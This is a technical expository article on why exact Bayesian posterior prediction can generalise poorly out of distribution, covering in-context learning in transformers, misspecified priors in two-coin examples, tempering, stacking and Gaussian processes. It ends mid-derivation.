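# When exact Bayesian prediction generalises poorly beyond the training distribution

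## What a Bayesian posterior predicts and what it promises

Bayesian inference is a method of learning from data. The learner starts with a probability for each explanation under consideration and uses Bayes' theorem to revise those probabilities as observations arrive. Statisticians use it to estimate unknown quantities and predict new observations. Since 2021, machine-learning researchers have also used it to explain how a language model picks up a task from a few examples in its input.

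The full Bayesian calculation is usually too large to carry out, and much of the literature concerns approximations to it. But a better approximation does not always give a better prediction. Even a learner that computes everything exactly can predict badly on a query unlike its training data (an out-of-distribution query). The size of the error depends on the learner's assumptions before training, and in some cases we can write those assumptions down and trace the error to them.

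### From prior to prediction

Suppose a grower has a sack of unlabelled seed, all from one of three strains. The grower knows how often each strain germinates in cool and in hot soil, and what share of the supplier's sacks contain each strain.

| Strain | Share of sacks (prior) | Germination rate, cool soil | Germination rate, hot soil | Posterior after three cool seeds germinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
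| A | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.11 |

The strain is the latent, the unobserved variable that fixes how the data arise. The shares are the prior, the probabilities of the latents before any data. Suppose the grower plants three seeds in cool soil and all three germinate. The likelihood of a latent is the probability of the data if that latent is the true one: 0.8³ = 0.512 for strains A and B, and 0.4³ = 0.064 for strain C. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they sum to one. With l for the latent and D for the data,

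p(l|D) = p(D|l) p(l) / p(D),

where p(D) is the sum of p(D|l) p(l) over all latents. The three products here are 0.1024, 0.1536 and 0.032, their sum is 0.288, and division gives the last column of the table. These new probabilities are the posterior.

To predict the outcome y of a new query x, the learner averages the predictions of all the latents, each weighted by its posterior probability:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,l) p(l|D) dl.

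The integral, which becomes a sum when the list of latents is finite, gives the posterior predictive. The formula assumes that someone who knew the latent would learn nothing more about y from the earlier data. For a fourth seed in cool soil, it gives a 76% chance of germination, up from 60% before planting. For a seed in hot soil, it gives 38%, down from 39%.

The 38% forecast for hot soil matches no single strain's germination rate, which is typical of Bayesian prediction. George, Liang and Xu (2006) study normal distributions with unknown mean in *Improved minimax predictive densities under Kullback–Leibler loss*, and point out that the posterior predictive matches no single latent's distribution unless the prior puts all its weight on one latent.

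### What exactness guarantees

A standard score for a probabilistic forecast is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A 38% forecast that the seed will germinate has a log loss of 1.40 bits if it does and 0.69 bits if it does not. Exact Bayesian prediction comes with one guarantee about this score. If the truth is drawn from the prior, then for any data and any query, the posterior predictive has the lowest expected log loss of all forecasts that use the same data.

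The proof takes a few lines. Fix the data D and the query x, and imagine a great many sacks from this supplier. Among the sacks that produce D, the strains occur in the posterior proportions, so the outcome y has exactly the distribution p(y|x,D). Call it p, and let q be any rival forecast. The expected loss of q minus the expected loss of p is

Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)] = KL(p‖q).

This quantity is the KL divergence, the average extra log loss from predicting with q when p generates the data. Its negative, Σ p(y) log [q(y)/p(y)], is at most Σ q(y) − Σ p(y) because log t never exceeds t − 1. That difference is at most zero, so the KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p.

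The argument doesn't depend on the distance between the query and the data. It holds for hot soil as well as cool soil, provided that the choice of query gives no information about the latent. This condition fails if the supplier recommends hot soil only to buyers of strain A, because the recommendation is then itself data about the strain. George and colleagues credit the result to the statistician Aitchison, who showed that the posterior predictive minimises the KL loss averaged over the prior.

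The guarantee holds only on average, so exact inference can do worse than a blind guess for a particular sack. Suppose the grower plants cool seeds until strain C is almost ruled out, leaving A at 40%, B at 60% and a hot-soil forecast of 38%. If the sack holds strain A, that forecast has an expected loss of 1.25 bits per seed, while a forecast of 50% that ignores the data loses exactly 1 bit. If the sack holds strain B, the exact forecast has an expected loss of 0.76 bits. Weighted 40 to 60, its two losses average 0.96 bits, slightly better than the blind guess, as the theorem requires. In *Learning Source Structure*, which compares neural networks with exact Bayesian predictors, Feder and Urbanke (2026) likewise note that no rival can beat exact Bayes on average when the test cases come from the prior, but that one may do so when the experimenter holds some parameters fixed.

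The formula does bound the excess loss when a particular latent l is true. The posterior predictive includes that latent's forecast with weight p(l|D), so its loss exceeds that forecast's loss by at most log 1/p(l|D). For strain A at 40%, the bound is 1.32 bits. By the same reasoning, the total excess over a whole sequence is at most log 1/p(l), which is 2.32 bits for strain A, however long the sequence is. But this bound on the total assumes that the grower finds out what each seed did. If nobody reports results from the hot field, the posterior never changes and the excess of about half a bit recurs with every query. There is no bound for a latent with prior probability zero.

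The guarantee also requires a prior whose probabilities sum to one. Statisticians sometimes use a flat prior over an unbounded range, which has infinite total weight. For a normal distribution with unknown mean, this prior yields a forecast with the lowest possible worst-case KL loss. But George and colleagues recount that, in three or more dimensions, Komaki found another forecast that is at least as good for every possible mean and better for some.

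### Why data can leave two hypotheses tied

Strains A and B differ enormously in hot soil, and no amount of planting in cool soil will tell them apart. To see why, write Bayes' rule for two latents and divide one by the other. The term p(D) cancels:

p(l₁|D) / p(l₂|D) = [p(D|l₁) / p(D|l₂)] × [p(l₁) / p(l₂)].

The left side is the posterior odds, and the last factor is the prior odds. Data enter only through the ratio of likelihoods, which, in the words of the entry *Inductive Logic* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, carries "the full import of the evidence". If the observations are independent once the latent is known, and the latent has no influence on which inputs occur, that ratio is a product with one factor per observation:

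p(y₁|x₁,l₁)/p(y₁|x₁,l₂) × p(y₂|x₂,l₁)/p(y₂|x₂,l₂) × …

If two latents give the same predictions at every training input, every factor equals one, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds however many observations there are. In the example, the odds of A to B stay at 2 to 3. Where the two latents disagree, the prior alone determines their relative weights. A second grower, whose supplier sells A and B in the ratio 3 to 2, would do the same exact calculation on the same cool-soil records and get a hot-soil forecast of 52% instead of 38%. Neither grower could tell from those records which forecast is closer to the truth.

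Strain B's probability did rise, from 30% to 53%, but only because strain C became less probable. Statisticians split the unknowns into a part that the data can identify and a part that they cannot. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states the general result that once the identified part is known, the data add nothing to prior knowledge of the rest. Here the cool-soil rate is the identified part. Given a cool-soil rate of 0.8, the hot-soil rate is 0.8 with probability 40% and 0.1 with probability 60%, both before and after planting. The same holds for continuous unknowns, including neural network weights that multiply an input that is always zero in training. If the prior on the unidentified part has infinite total weight, no amount of data will turn it into a proper distribution.

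A philosophical puzzle about emeralds illustrates the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* defines a thing as "grue" if it is green before the first second of 2030 or blue from then on. Every green emerald anyone has examined fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The two sentences have the same grammatical form, so a prior that depended only on form would give them equal probability. An exact Bayesian who used that prior and considered only these two hypotheses would give even odds on whether emeralds will be green or blue in 2030.

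The odds stay fixed only where the predictions agree exactly. If strain B germinated 79% of the time in cool soil instead of 80%, the data would eventually separate it from A, but slowly. Each observation moves the log odds on average by the KL divergence between the two predictions, so it would take about 7,500 seeds from a sack of strain A, sown in cool soil, to shift the odds by a factor of ten.

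### How training on many tasks leads to the same prediction

A neural network can arrive at the posterior predictive without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. Two groups explained how in late 2021 for in-context learning, in which a network learns a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. Xie and colleagues applied the reasoning to language models. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues used it in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) to build prior-data fitted networks, which are transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models) trained on artificial datasets sampled from a chosen prior.

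Training runs as follows. A program draws a latent l from the prior and uses it to generate a small dataset D and one further pair (x, y). The network receives D and x, but not l, and outputs a distribution q(y|x,D). The program then adjusts the network's weights to reduce −log q(y|x,D), and starts again with a fresh latent. Each latent fixes one task, so the network meets an endless stream of tasks. Its average loss is the cross-entropy,

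L = E[−log q(y|x,D)].

Now sort the training cases into groups that share the same D and the same x. The network must give one and the same output to every case in a group, although different latents lie behind them. Within the group those latents occur in the posterior proportions, so the outcomes follow p(y|x,D). By the calculation in the earlier proof, the group's average loss equals the loss of p(y|x,D) itself plus the KL divergence from p(y|x,D) to q(y|x,D). The first part does not depend on the network's weights. Averaged over all groups,

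L = constant + E[KL(p(y|x,D) ‖ q(y|x,D))].

Any reduction in the training loss therefore reduces the average KL divergence between the posterior predictive and the network's output. In a stream of simulated seed sacks, the seed would germinate in 38% of the hot-soil queries that follow three germinations in cool soil, so an output of 38% would minimise the loss on those queries.

Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) generalised the argument in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*. They regard it as the natural way to interpret any training run in which each example is new, whereas the older picture was of a network fitting one fixed dataset. The network recovers the posterior predictive exactly only with unlimited training data, an architecture that can represent the answer and an optimiser that finds it. Many prior-data fitted networks describe a continuous outcome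 with a bar chart over a bounded range, and *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (2026) shows that even the best such network outputs a truncated and discretised version of the posterior predictive.

A model that met all these conditions would be an ideal in-context learner. It would output exactly the posterior predictive implied by its pretraining distribution, the distribution of tasks and sequences it was trained on. Feder and Urbanke call this ideal learner "informed Bayes". Its forecasts follow from the pretraining distribution alone, so one can often compute them without training a model.

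Trained transformers can come very close to exact Bayesian prediction. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained a small transformer on random one-to-one pairings of 20 symbols. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such pairings and the training set held 100,000, so memorising them could not help. On symbols new to the sequence, the network's predictions differed from the exact posterior predictive by a KL divergence of less than a thousandth of a nat (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Size and training matter more when the structure is hidden. Feder and Urbanke used sequences drawn from 16 symbols, in which each symbol stood for a pair of independent variables under a code that changed with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the loss of exact Bayesian prediction was 0.038 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor given the code and the transition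 probabilities. For two-layer transformers this excess was between 0.13 and 0.15 bits, about the same as for a Bayesian predictor that did not model the pairs. For eight-layer transformers with more training, it was 0.040 bits.

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) splits a network's risk under squared error into two parts. The first is the "Bayes gap", the distance between the network and the ideal learner, which predicts the posterior mean. The second is the posterior variance, which no network can remove. When the inputs in a prompt come from a different distribution than those in pretraining, the paper's bound on the Bayes gap grows in proportion to the distance between the two distributions. A larger network or a longer training run can shrink the Bayes gap, but neither helps where the ideal learner itself predicts badly.

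For language models the latent is harder to name. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) supposes that each document starts from a hidden "concept", such as the conventions of a short biography, which moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model must infer the concept from the words so far. A prompt that lists famous people with their nationalities provides evidence for the same concept, but it also adds noise, because ordinary documents rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". After n examples, the likelihood of a rival concept relative to the right one is exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. Xie and colleagues proved that r converges to a negative value when the evidence within each example outweighs the noise between examples. The relative likelihood of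 each rival then shrinks exponentially with n, and the model's most probable answer becomes the correct one. The proof assumes that the model fits its pretraining distribution exactly.

It is less certain how well the Bayesian ideal describes today's largest models. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) expect models to approach it as they improve, but note that a given model may fall short because of limited data, limited capacity, imperfect optimisation or unfamiliar inputs.

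### Two posteriors that both go by the name "true"

Papers on this subject use "the true posterior" for two different objects. In work on Bayesian neural networks, it is the distribution over a network's weights given one dataset. The modeller chooses a prior over the weights, often a simple normal distribution, and asks which weights remain plausible after seeing the data. "True" here means exact rather than approximate.

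In work on in-context learning, the posterior is a distribution over tasks, given a context. The network's weights are fixed, the examples in the input are the data, and the prior is the mix of tasks in pretraining. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter are referring to this posterior when they describe training as an approximation of the true posterior "as defined by the data-generating process". A network with a single setting of its weights can output it without having a posterior over weights. Agarwal and colleagues also distinguish between the two posteriors, and claim a match only for the one over tasks.

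Both usages can also apply to one system. In one experiment from their 2021 paper, Müller and colleagues generated the training datasets from small random neural networks, so the latent behind each dataset was a set of weights. The trained transformer, with its own weights fixed, then approximated an average over the possible weights of another network. In both usages, "true" does not mean that the prior matches the situation in which someone will use the predictions.

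### Three ways to be out of distribution

A query can lie in a region of inputs that the training data never covered, such as hot soil for a grower who has planted only in cool soil. If test inputs come from a new distribution but the rule linking inputs to outputs stays the same, the change is a covariate shift. The posterior is still well defined, each latent still gives a prediction, and the average-case guarantee still applies. The forecast can nevertheless be poor because of the unchanged odds.

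A trained network's predictions outside its training data are less constrained than those of an explicit Bayesian calculation. If its training stream never contained a hot-soil query, no term of the training loss measures its output for one, so that output depends on the architecture and on accidents of training. In their 2024 paper, Müller and colleagues trained 100 small networks to output 0 for the input 0 and 1 for the input 1. All of them learned the two points, but each behaved differently between the points. Adding a little random noise to the training inputs, enough to cover the gap, made the networks far more consistent with each other.

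A task can also be missing from the prior. Suppose the sack holds a fourth strain that the grower has never heard of. The prior's support is the set of latents to which it gives positive probability or density, and the prior is misspecified when no latent in that set describes the process that generates the data. The rule still produces a posterior over the three known strains, and more data tend to concentrate it on the one closest to the true process. Guarantees that the posterior will concentrate on the true task exclude this case. The concentration theorem in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) requires positive prior density at the true task, and Xie and colleagues likewise assume that the prompt's concept belongs to the family seen in pretraining.

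Feder and Urbanke measured how much excess loss a task missing from training can cause. They trained transformers on sequences of 64 symbols, each standing for a pair of values under a fixed code, with the two values evolving independently. For the test, they scrambled the code. A predictor limited to independent pairs cannot represent the scrambled source, and they calculated from the source's entropies that its excess loss would level off at 2.237 bits per symbol as the sequence grew. After 1,024 symbols, the exact Bayesian predictor's excess loss was 2.299 bits per symbol and the transformer's was 2.309.

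A prior that contains the right latents in the wrong proportions does much less harm. Feder and Urbanke also trained one transformer on coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins of every bias. On coins with those two biases, the second transformer's total loss over 256 predictions was only 2.293 bits higher than the first's. The exact calculation gives a difference of 2.290 bits.

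It can be unclear whether a task is missing from the prior. Genewein and colleagues observe that a coin bias that never came up in training is not missing if the prior was uniform over all biases. Nobody can inspect a language model's prior, however. In a post on the work of Xie and colleagues, the Stanford AI Lab discusses a test in which GPT-3, a 2020 language model, learned from examples to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports, a task that hardly occurs in ordinary text. The lab suggests that a concept may be a combination of several latents, so that a new combination of familiar parts still has positive prior probability. That would make the result consistent with the Bayesian account, but it also makes the account harder to refute, because almost any success could count as such a combination.

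Finally, the context itself can have probability zero under the prior. Suppose that none of the three strains can germinate in frozen soil, but one of the grower's seeds does. Every likelihood is then zero, so p(D) is zero and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. No posterior exists, so there is no exact prediction for a network to approximate. For continuous measurements, where every exact value has probability zero, the same problem arises when the densities are zero. Later observations don't help, because every longer context that includes the impossible event also has probability zero. Xie and colleagues had to rule this case out by assumption. Prompts that string unrelated examples together are improbable as documents, so their proof requires every transition between hidden states to have some minimum probability under the right concept. A trained network will still produce an output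 for an impossible context, but no training example provided information about what that output should be.

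## A fair coin and a learner that knows only two biased coins

Exact inference can go wrong even when the prior rules out none of the data. In their 2024 paper, Müller and colleagues describe a learner whose prior allows only two coins, which land heads with probabilities 0.3 and 0.6. The learner watches tosses of a fair coin. Every sequence of tosses has positive probability under the prior, so a posterior always exists. Each toss is like the ones before it, so there is no covariate shift. The only fault is misspecification, because the prior leaves out the fair coin.

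Suppose the two coins start with equal probability and exactly half the tosses land heads. A head multiplies the odds of the 0.6 coin over the 0.3 coin by 0.6/0.3 = 2, and a tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.7 = 4/7. A head and a tail together multiply the odds by 8/7, so after n tosses the odds are (8/7)^(n/2). If w is the posterior probability of the 0.6 coin, the learner forecasts heads with probability p = 0.3 + 0.3w. The expected log loss of this forecast exceeds that of the correct forecast, 0.5, by −½ ln[4p(1 − p)], the KL divergence between the fair coin and the forecast.

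| Balanced tosses seen | Posterior of the 0.6 coin | Forecast for heads | Excess log loss (nats per toss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.0050 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.498 | 0.00001 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.538 | 0.0028 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.590 | 0.0164 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.600 | 0.0203 |

The forecast is almost perfect after ten tosses only because it passes 0.5 on its way from 0.45 to 0.6. The excess loss returns to its initial value after about 24 tosses and eventually reaches four times that value, so the learner would have done better to ignore the data and keep forecasting 0.45.

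Real sequences are rarely balanced, and the learner does worse on them. Müller and colleagues average the forecast over every possible sequence of tosses. After ten tosses the average is 0.48, but individual forecasts vary between 0.3 and 0.6. The excess loss, averaged in the same way, is about 0.018 nats after ten tosses and 0.024 after 100. About 14% of runs of 100 tosses have 44 heads or fewer, and in those the learner still favours the 0.3 coin, the worse of the two.

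### Why the posterior settles on a wrong coin

Let q be the true distribution of a toss, and let a and b be two latents. Each toss changes the log odds of a over b by log p(y|a) − log p(y|b). To find the average change, add and subtract log q(y):

E[log p(y|a) − log p(y|b)] = KL(q‖b) − KL(q‖a).

The divergence from the fair coin is 0.0872 nats to the 0.3 coin and 0.0204 nats to the 0.6 coin, so the log odds in favour of the 0.6 coin grow by 0.0668 nats per toss on average. This growth is proportional to the number of tosses, while the random fluctuations grow only with the square root of that number. The odds therefore grow exponentially, and the posterior concentrates on the 0.6 coin. The same happens with any true coin that lands heads more than 44.7% of the time.

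*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) proved a general version of this result. Under certain conditions, all the posterior probability ends up in a set of latents that Berk called the asymptotic carrier. In the coin example, this set contains only the 0.6 coin. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the theory to models with infinitely many parameters, and showed that the posterior concentrates near the latents in the prior's support with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. This theorem needs stronger conditions than its counterpart for correct models.

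The usual reassurance that enough data will correct a poor prior therefore doesn't apply. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. If the prior has the right latents in the wrong proportions, the error fades as data accumulate, but if every latent is wrong, more data generally cannot help. The learner's confidence is also misleading, because a posterior of 0.999 for the 0.6 coin means only that this coin fits the tosses far better than the 0.3 coin does.

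One guarantee from the first section still holds. Over any sequence, the learner's total log loss exceeds that of the 0.6 coin by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because that coin had a prior probability of one half. But the guarantee only compares the learner with single latents. The 0.6 coin is the better of the two here, and it still loses an average of 0.0204 nats per toss more than a perfect forecaster, so the learner's total excess over that forecaster grows without limit.

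### Two coins that are equally wrong

The machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár describes a symmetric version in an undated note, *A Research Question*. The learner's two coins land heads with probability 1/3 and 2/3, and the true coin is again fair. With equal prior weights, the learner's first forecast is exactly right. The two coins are equally far from the true one, so the log odds between them have no average drift. One might therefore expect the forecast to stay near one half.

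The learner's odds tend to move away from even as the tosses accumulate. Each head adds ln 2 to the log odds of the 2/3 coin and each tail subtracts ln 2, so the log odds follow a random walk, whose typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of tosses. After 100 tosses, ten more heads than tails is not unusual, and it puts the odds at 1,024 to 1 in favour of the 2/3 coin. The learner is more than 99% sure of one coin or the other in 48% of runs of 100 tosses, and in 94% of runs of 10,000. When it is nearly certain of either coin, its excess loss is about 0.059 nats per toss, compared with zero at even odds.

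The random walk also returns to zero repeatedly, though at ever longer intervals, so the posterior never stops switching between favouring one coin and favouring the other. Berk's theorem allows for this because the asymptotic carrier can contain several latents, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior does not converge to any fixed distribution over them.

A similar problem can occur when biologists infer evolutionary trees from genetic data. *Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution*, which introduces a journal issue on the subject, describes a case in which a full Bayesian analysis can become increasingly certain of an incorrect tree as data accumulate. This happens when the dataset is very large and the candidate trees are nearly equally correct or nearly equally wrong.

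Huszár asks what a transformer would do if its training sequences came only from the 1/3 and 2/3 coins. It might follow the exact posterior, do better than it, or produce nonsense, and the training loss would be nearly the same in each case. Among training sequences of 100 tosses, about one in 4,500 has exactly 50 heads. Among sequences of 1,000 tosses, fewer than one in 10²⁶ has exactly 500 heads, so none would appear in training.

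### The mixture that Bayes' rule leaves behind

In both examples, the learner could have forecast the correct probability by mixing its two coins. In Müller and colleagues' example, a fixed weight of 2/3 on the 0.6 coin and 1/3 on the 0.3 coin gives a forecast of exactly 0.5 for every toss. The exact posterior reaches these weights after about ten balanced tosses, then keeps shifting towards the 0.6 coin.

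To see why, compare the probabilities that the two ways of mixing assign to a whole sequence. The Bayesian learner with equal prior weights uses

½ ∏ p(yᵢ|a) + ½ ∏ p(yᵢ|b),

which describes someone who picks a coin once and tosses it every time. The fixed mixture uses

∏ [w p(yᵢ|a) + (1 − w) p(yᵢ|b)],

which describes someone who picks a coin afresh before each toss. With w = 2/3 the second process behaves exactly like a fair coin. After 1,000 balanced tosses, the data are more than 700 million times as probable under it as under the 0.6 coin. That comparison plays no part in the learner's calculation, because the prior gives the second process no probability. Bayes' rule only divides belief between the hypotheses that a single coin, a or b, produced every toss.

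Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, draws the same distinction. He calls Bayesian averaging a method of "soft model selection", in which the weights reflect only the learner's current uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. In his example, a point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of three overlapping circles. Under each hypothesis, a single circle marks the class. An equal vote among the three hypotheses would classify every point correctly, but the Bayesian average becomes less accurate with more data, as its weight shifts to the circle that fits slightly better. Minka notes that this happens even if two hypotheses have error rates of 20% and 19.99%.

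### Half the data on a straight line

The learner's poor performance is perhaps unsurprising given that it has only two latents, but Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, also found problems with a much richer, standard prior. They simulated a linear regression with 50 candidate predictors, only four of which affected the outcome. The prior covered models with anywhere from zero to all 50 predictors and used the usual distributions for the coefficients and the noise.

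The prior was wrong about the noise, because every latent assumed that its variance was the same at every input. In the simulation, a fair coin decided whether each data point was ordinary or "easy". Ordinary points had random inputs and noise with a variance of 1/20. At easy points, all inputs and the outcome were exactly zero. No latent describes this mixture, but the prior contained the correct regression function, and the latent with the smallest KL divergence from the truth used exactly the right four predictors. The easy points also look harmless because they lie exactly on the correct function.

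The exact posterior nevertheless moved towards models with a growing number of useless predictors. Its squared error was poor, and the errors it predicted were smaller than its actual errors. It recovered only at large sample sizes, and needed much more data when the prior allowed 100 predictors than when it allowed 50. In a control experiment with constant noise, the same method performed excellently with either limit.

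The explanation here differs from the one for the coin. Averaging many complex models produces a forecast that is narrow where the inputs are zero and wide elsewhere. No single latent has this shape, but the shape fits the data well because the outcome never varies where the inputs are zero. In one run, after about 90 points, the Bayesian forecast's total log loss was about 30 nats lower than that of the best single latent. If the prior had been right, a lead that large would have had a probability below e⁻³⁰. Grünwald and van Ommen call the effect hypercompression because log loss is linked to the length of a compressed file.

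The posterior in the regression stays away from the closest latent instead of settling on it as the coin posterior does, and the harm is to squared error rather than log loss. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), the longer first version of the paper, says that standard Bayes is "just fine" for anyone who cares only about log loss. The experiment therefore shows that misspecification can do damage under a reasonable prior, but it is not a larger version of the coin's failure.

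The case is also contrived, and the paper describes its design as "evilly chosen". The same effects appeared on a smaller scale when the easy points were moved away from zero and given a little noise. The paper also cites later work in which its proposed repair substantially outperformed standard Bayes on several real datasets.

### Giving the data less weight

That repair starts from a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood carries a power η:

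posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the learner never learns anything. (Some work on neural networks for images instead favours powers above one, known as cold posteriors.) Grünwald and van Ommen show why a power below one can help. Write l* for the latent closest to the truth, and replace each latent l by a reweighted version whose density is

true density × [p(y|x,l) / p(y|x,l*)]^η.

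The reweighted version of l* is the true density, since the ratio equals one. If η is small enough, no reweighted density sums to more than one, and any missing probability can be assigned to an outcome that never occurs. The reweighted latents then include a correct model. Ordinary Bayesian updating on them gives exactly the tempered posterior, because the true density and p(y|x,l*) are the same for every latent and cancel. The learner can therefore compute this posterior without knowing either one, but it needs a suitable η.

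Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm chooses the power η from the data. For each candidate value, it goes through the observations in order, computes the tempered posterior from the earlier observations, and records the expected log loss on the current one for a single latent drawn at random from that posterior. It then chooses the η with the lowest total loss. An ordinary Bayesian choice of η would score the averaged forecast instead. This fails in the regression because hypercompression makes the averaged forecast look good, a benefit that a single random latent cannot get.

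In the regression experiments, SafeBayes needed about twice as many points to reach a given squared error as it did with constant noise, as expected when half the points carry almost no information. With a correct model, it did slightly worse than standard Bayes. It takes a lot of computation, since the experiments required a new posterior for each of 25 values of η at every data point. The supplementary material to the 2017 paper also acknowledges some problems of misspecification that neither tempering nor SafeBayes can solve.

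The two coins appear to be one of them. On balanced data, a tempered posterior after n tosses is identical to the ordinary posterior after ηn tosses, so a fixed η of 0.5 only doubles the number of tosses it takes to reach the wrong answer. To keep the forecast at 0.5, η would have to shrink as 10.4/n, so that the data never counted for more than about ten tosses. SafeBayes would not choose such a value, because the expected loss of a coin drawn at random from the posterior is lowest when the draw is always the 0.6 coin. In a typical run it would therefore select η = 1, which concentrates the posterior fastest.

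McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit on tempering for forecasts in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*. The choice of power affects predictions in small samples but makes no meaningful difference in moderate or large ones, once the posterior has concentrated. Jewson instead describes using tempering to widen a parameter posterior that is too narrow.

### Scoring the mixture instead of its parts

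Stacking chooses fixed weights for the latents so that the weighted forecast scores as well as possible on data held out from fitting, rather than trying to find a true latent. The two coins have no parameters to fit, so stacking picks the mixture whose forecast matches the observed share of heads, as long as that share lies between 0.3 and 0.6. For a fair coin, the expected excess loss after n tosses is roughly 1/(2n) nats, or about 0.005 after 100 tosses and 0.0005 after 1,000, while the Bayesian learner's excess approaches 0.0204.

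Stacking is erratic with little data. After a single toss, it puts all its weight on one coin. Its weights are not probabilities that a latent is true, and they suit only the kind of query used to score the forecasts. In the first section's seed example, strains A and B make identical forecasts for cool soil, so we can't use scores from cool-soil seeds to decide how to weight the strains for hot soil.

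Some recent work builds the same aim into the posterior. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, start from the fact that the ordinary posterior is the distribution Q over latents that minimises

−(1/n) Σ ∫ log p(yᵢ|l) dQ(l) + KL(Q‖prior)/n.

The first term is the average loss of the individual latents, and the second is a penalty for departing from the prior. As n grows, the penalty fades, and Q collapses onto the latent with the lowest loss. The predictively oriented posterior instead minimises

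−(1/n) Σ log ∫ p(yᵢ|l) dQ(l) + KL(Q‖prior)/n.

The only change is that the logarithm now applies to the averaged forecast, so the objective measures how well the latents predict together under Q. For the two coins and 100 balanced tosses, a weight of 0.65 on the 0.6 coin minimises the objective and gives a forecast of 0.495. With more data, the weight tends to 2/3. McLatchie and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, such a posterior converges to the best mixture when the model is wrong and concentrates on the true latent when the model is right.

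The new posterior is harder to compute. It has no explicit density, and a learner cannot update it using only the previous posterior and one new observation, as Bayes' rule allows. Its general form also has a learning rate that must be set. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) makes the computation easier by replacing Q with a group of m equally weighted latents. The group has an explicit density, so standard sampling software can handle it, and for a fixed dataset the approximation error shrinks at least as fast as 1/m.

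### The reply that the prior was wrong

A Bayesian can accept these calculations and still blame the prior, because someone who thinks the coin might be fair should not give that possibility a probability of zero. If the learner had given a fair coin 1% and split the rest equally between the two biased coins, about 190 balanced tosses would have made the fair coin as probable as the 0.6 coin, and after 1,000 tosses the learner would be practically certain of it. A uniform prior over all biases also works, and as the first section showed, it predicts only slightly worse when the coin does have one of two known biases.

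Minka makes this reply for mixtures, advising a learner who suspects that the truth is a combination of hypotheses to put the prior on combinations and then apply Bayes' rule as usual. In his circle problem, this learner would converge to the equal vote. For the two coins, this means putting a prior on the weight w, which is the same as a prior on biases from 0.3 to 0.6.

On this view, the newer methods seem less like alternatives to Bayesian inference. McLatchie and colleagues show that under log loss their group of m latents follows an ordinary, though tempered, Bayesian posterior for a different model, in which each observation comes from an equal mixture of m latents. Three latents are enough for the two coins, because two copies of the 0.6 coin and one of the 0.3 coin average to a fair coin. The biologists' work also gives the reply some support, because new priors on the trees' branch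 lengths improved their results.

It is hard to know which possibilities to add. In the regression experiment, going from 50 to 100 predictors made the prior larger, but the exact posterior did worse. The prior lacked a latent whose noise depended on the input, and nothing in the usual recipe for a regression prior would have suggested one. Jewson agrees that a better model would remove many of the problems, but warns that even very complex models can be misspecified, and that flexible ones may take a lot of computation and be hard to interpret. In the blog post *Difficulties with Bayesian model averaging* (2011), the statistician Andrew Gelman prefers to expand a model continuously rather than average over a list of separate ones. But he adds that anyone who wants averaged predictions might do better to optimise a measure of predictive error directly.

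## Gaussian processes far from their data

The learner in the coin example had only two latents. A Gaussian process is a prior with infinitely many, each of which is a whole function from inputs to outputs. Statisticians use these priors to predict continuous quantities from limited data. If the noise is normally distributed, matrix algebra gives the exact posterior. (Bayesian neural networks also become Gaussian processes as their layers grow infinitely wide.)

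The standard textbook is *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006). Its chapter *Regression* treats an unknown function's value at every input as a random variable and requires any finite set of these values to have a joint normal distribution. The modeller chooses a mean function m(x), the expected value at x before any data, and a kernel k(x,x′), the covariance between the values at x and x′. If the covariance is high, observing the function at x reveals a lot about its value at x′.

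Suppose the mean function is zero. Let y be the list of observed outputs, K the table of kernel values between every pair of training inputs, k\* the list of kernel values between the query x\* and each training input, σ² the noise variance, and I the identity matrix. The posterior for the function's value at x\* is then normal, with

mean = k\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x\*,x\*) − k\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k\*.

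The variance equals its prior value, k(x\*,x\*), minus a term that depends on how strongly the query is correlated with the training inputs. The outputs y appear only in the formula for the mean. For a fixed kernel, the variance therefore depends on where the observations are, not on how well the model fits them.

### One observation and two kernels

Suppose a learner makes one noise-free observation, y = 2 at x = 1. The formulas reduce to

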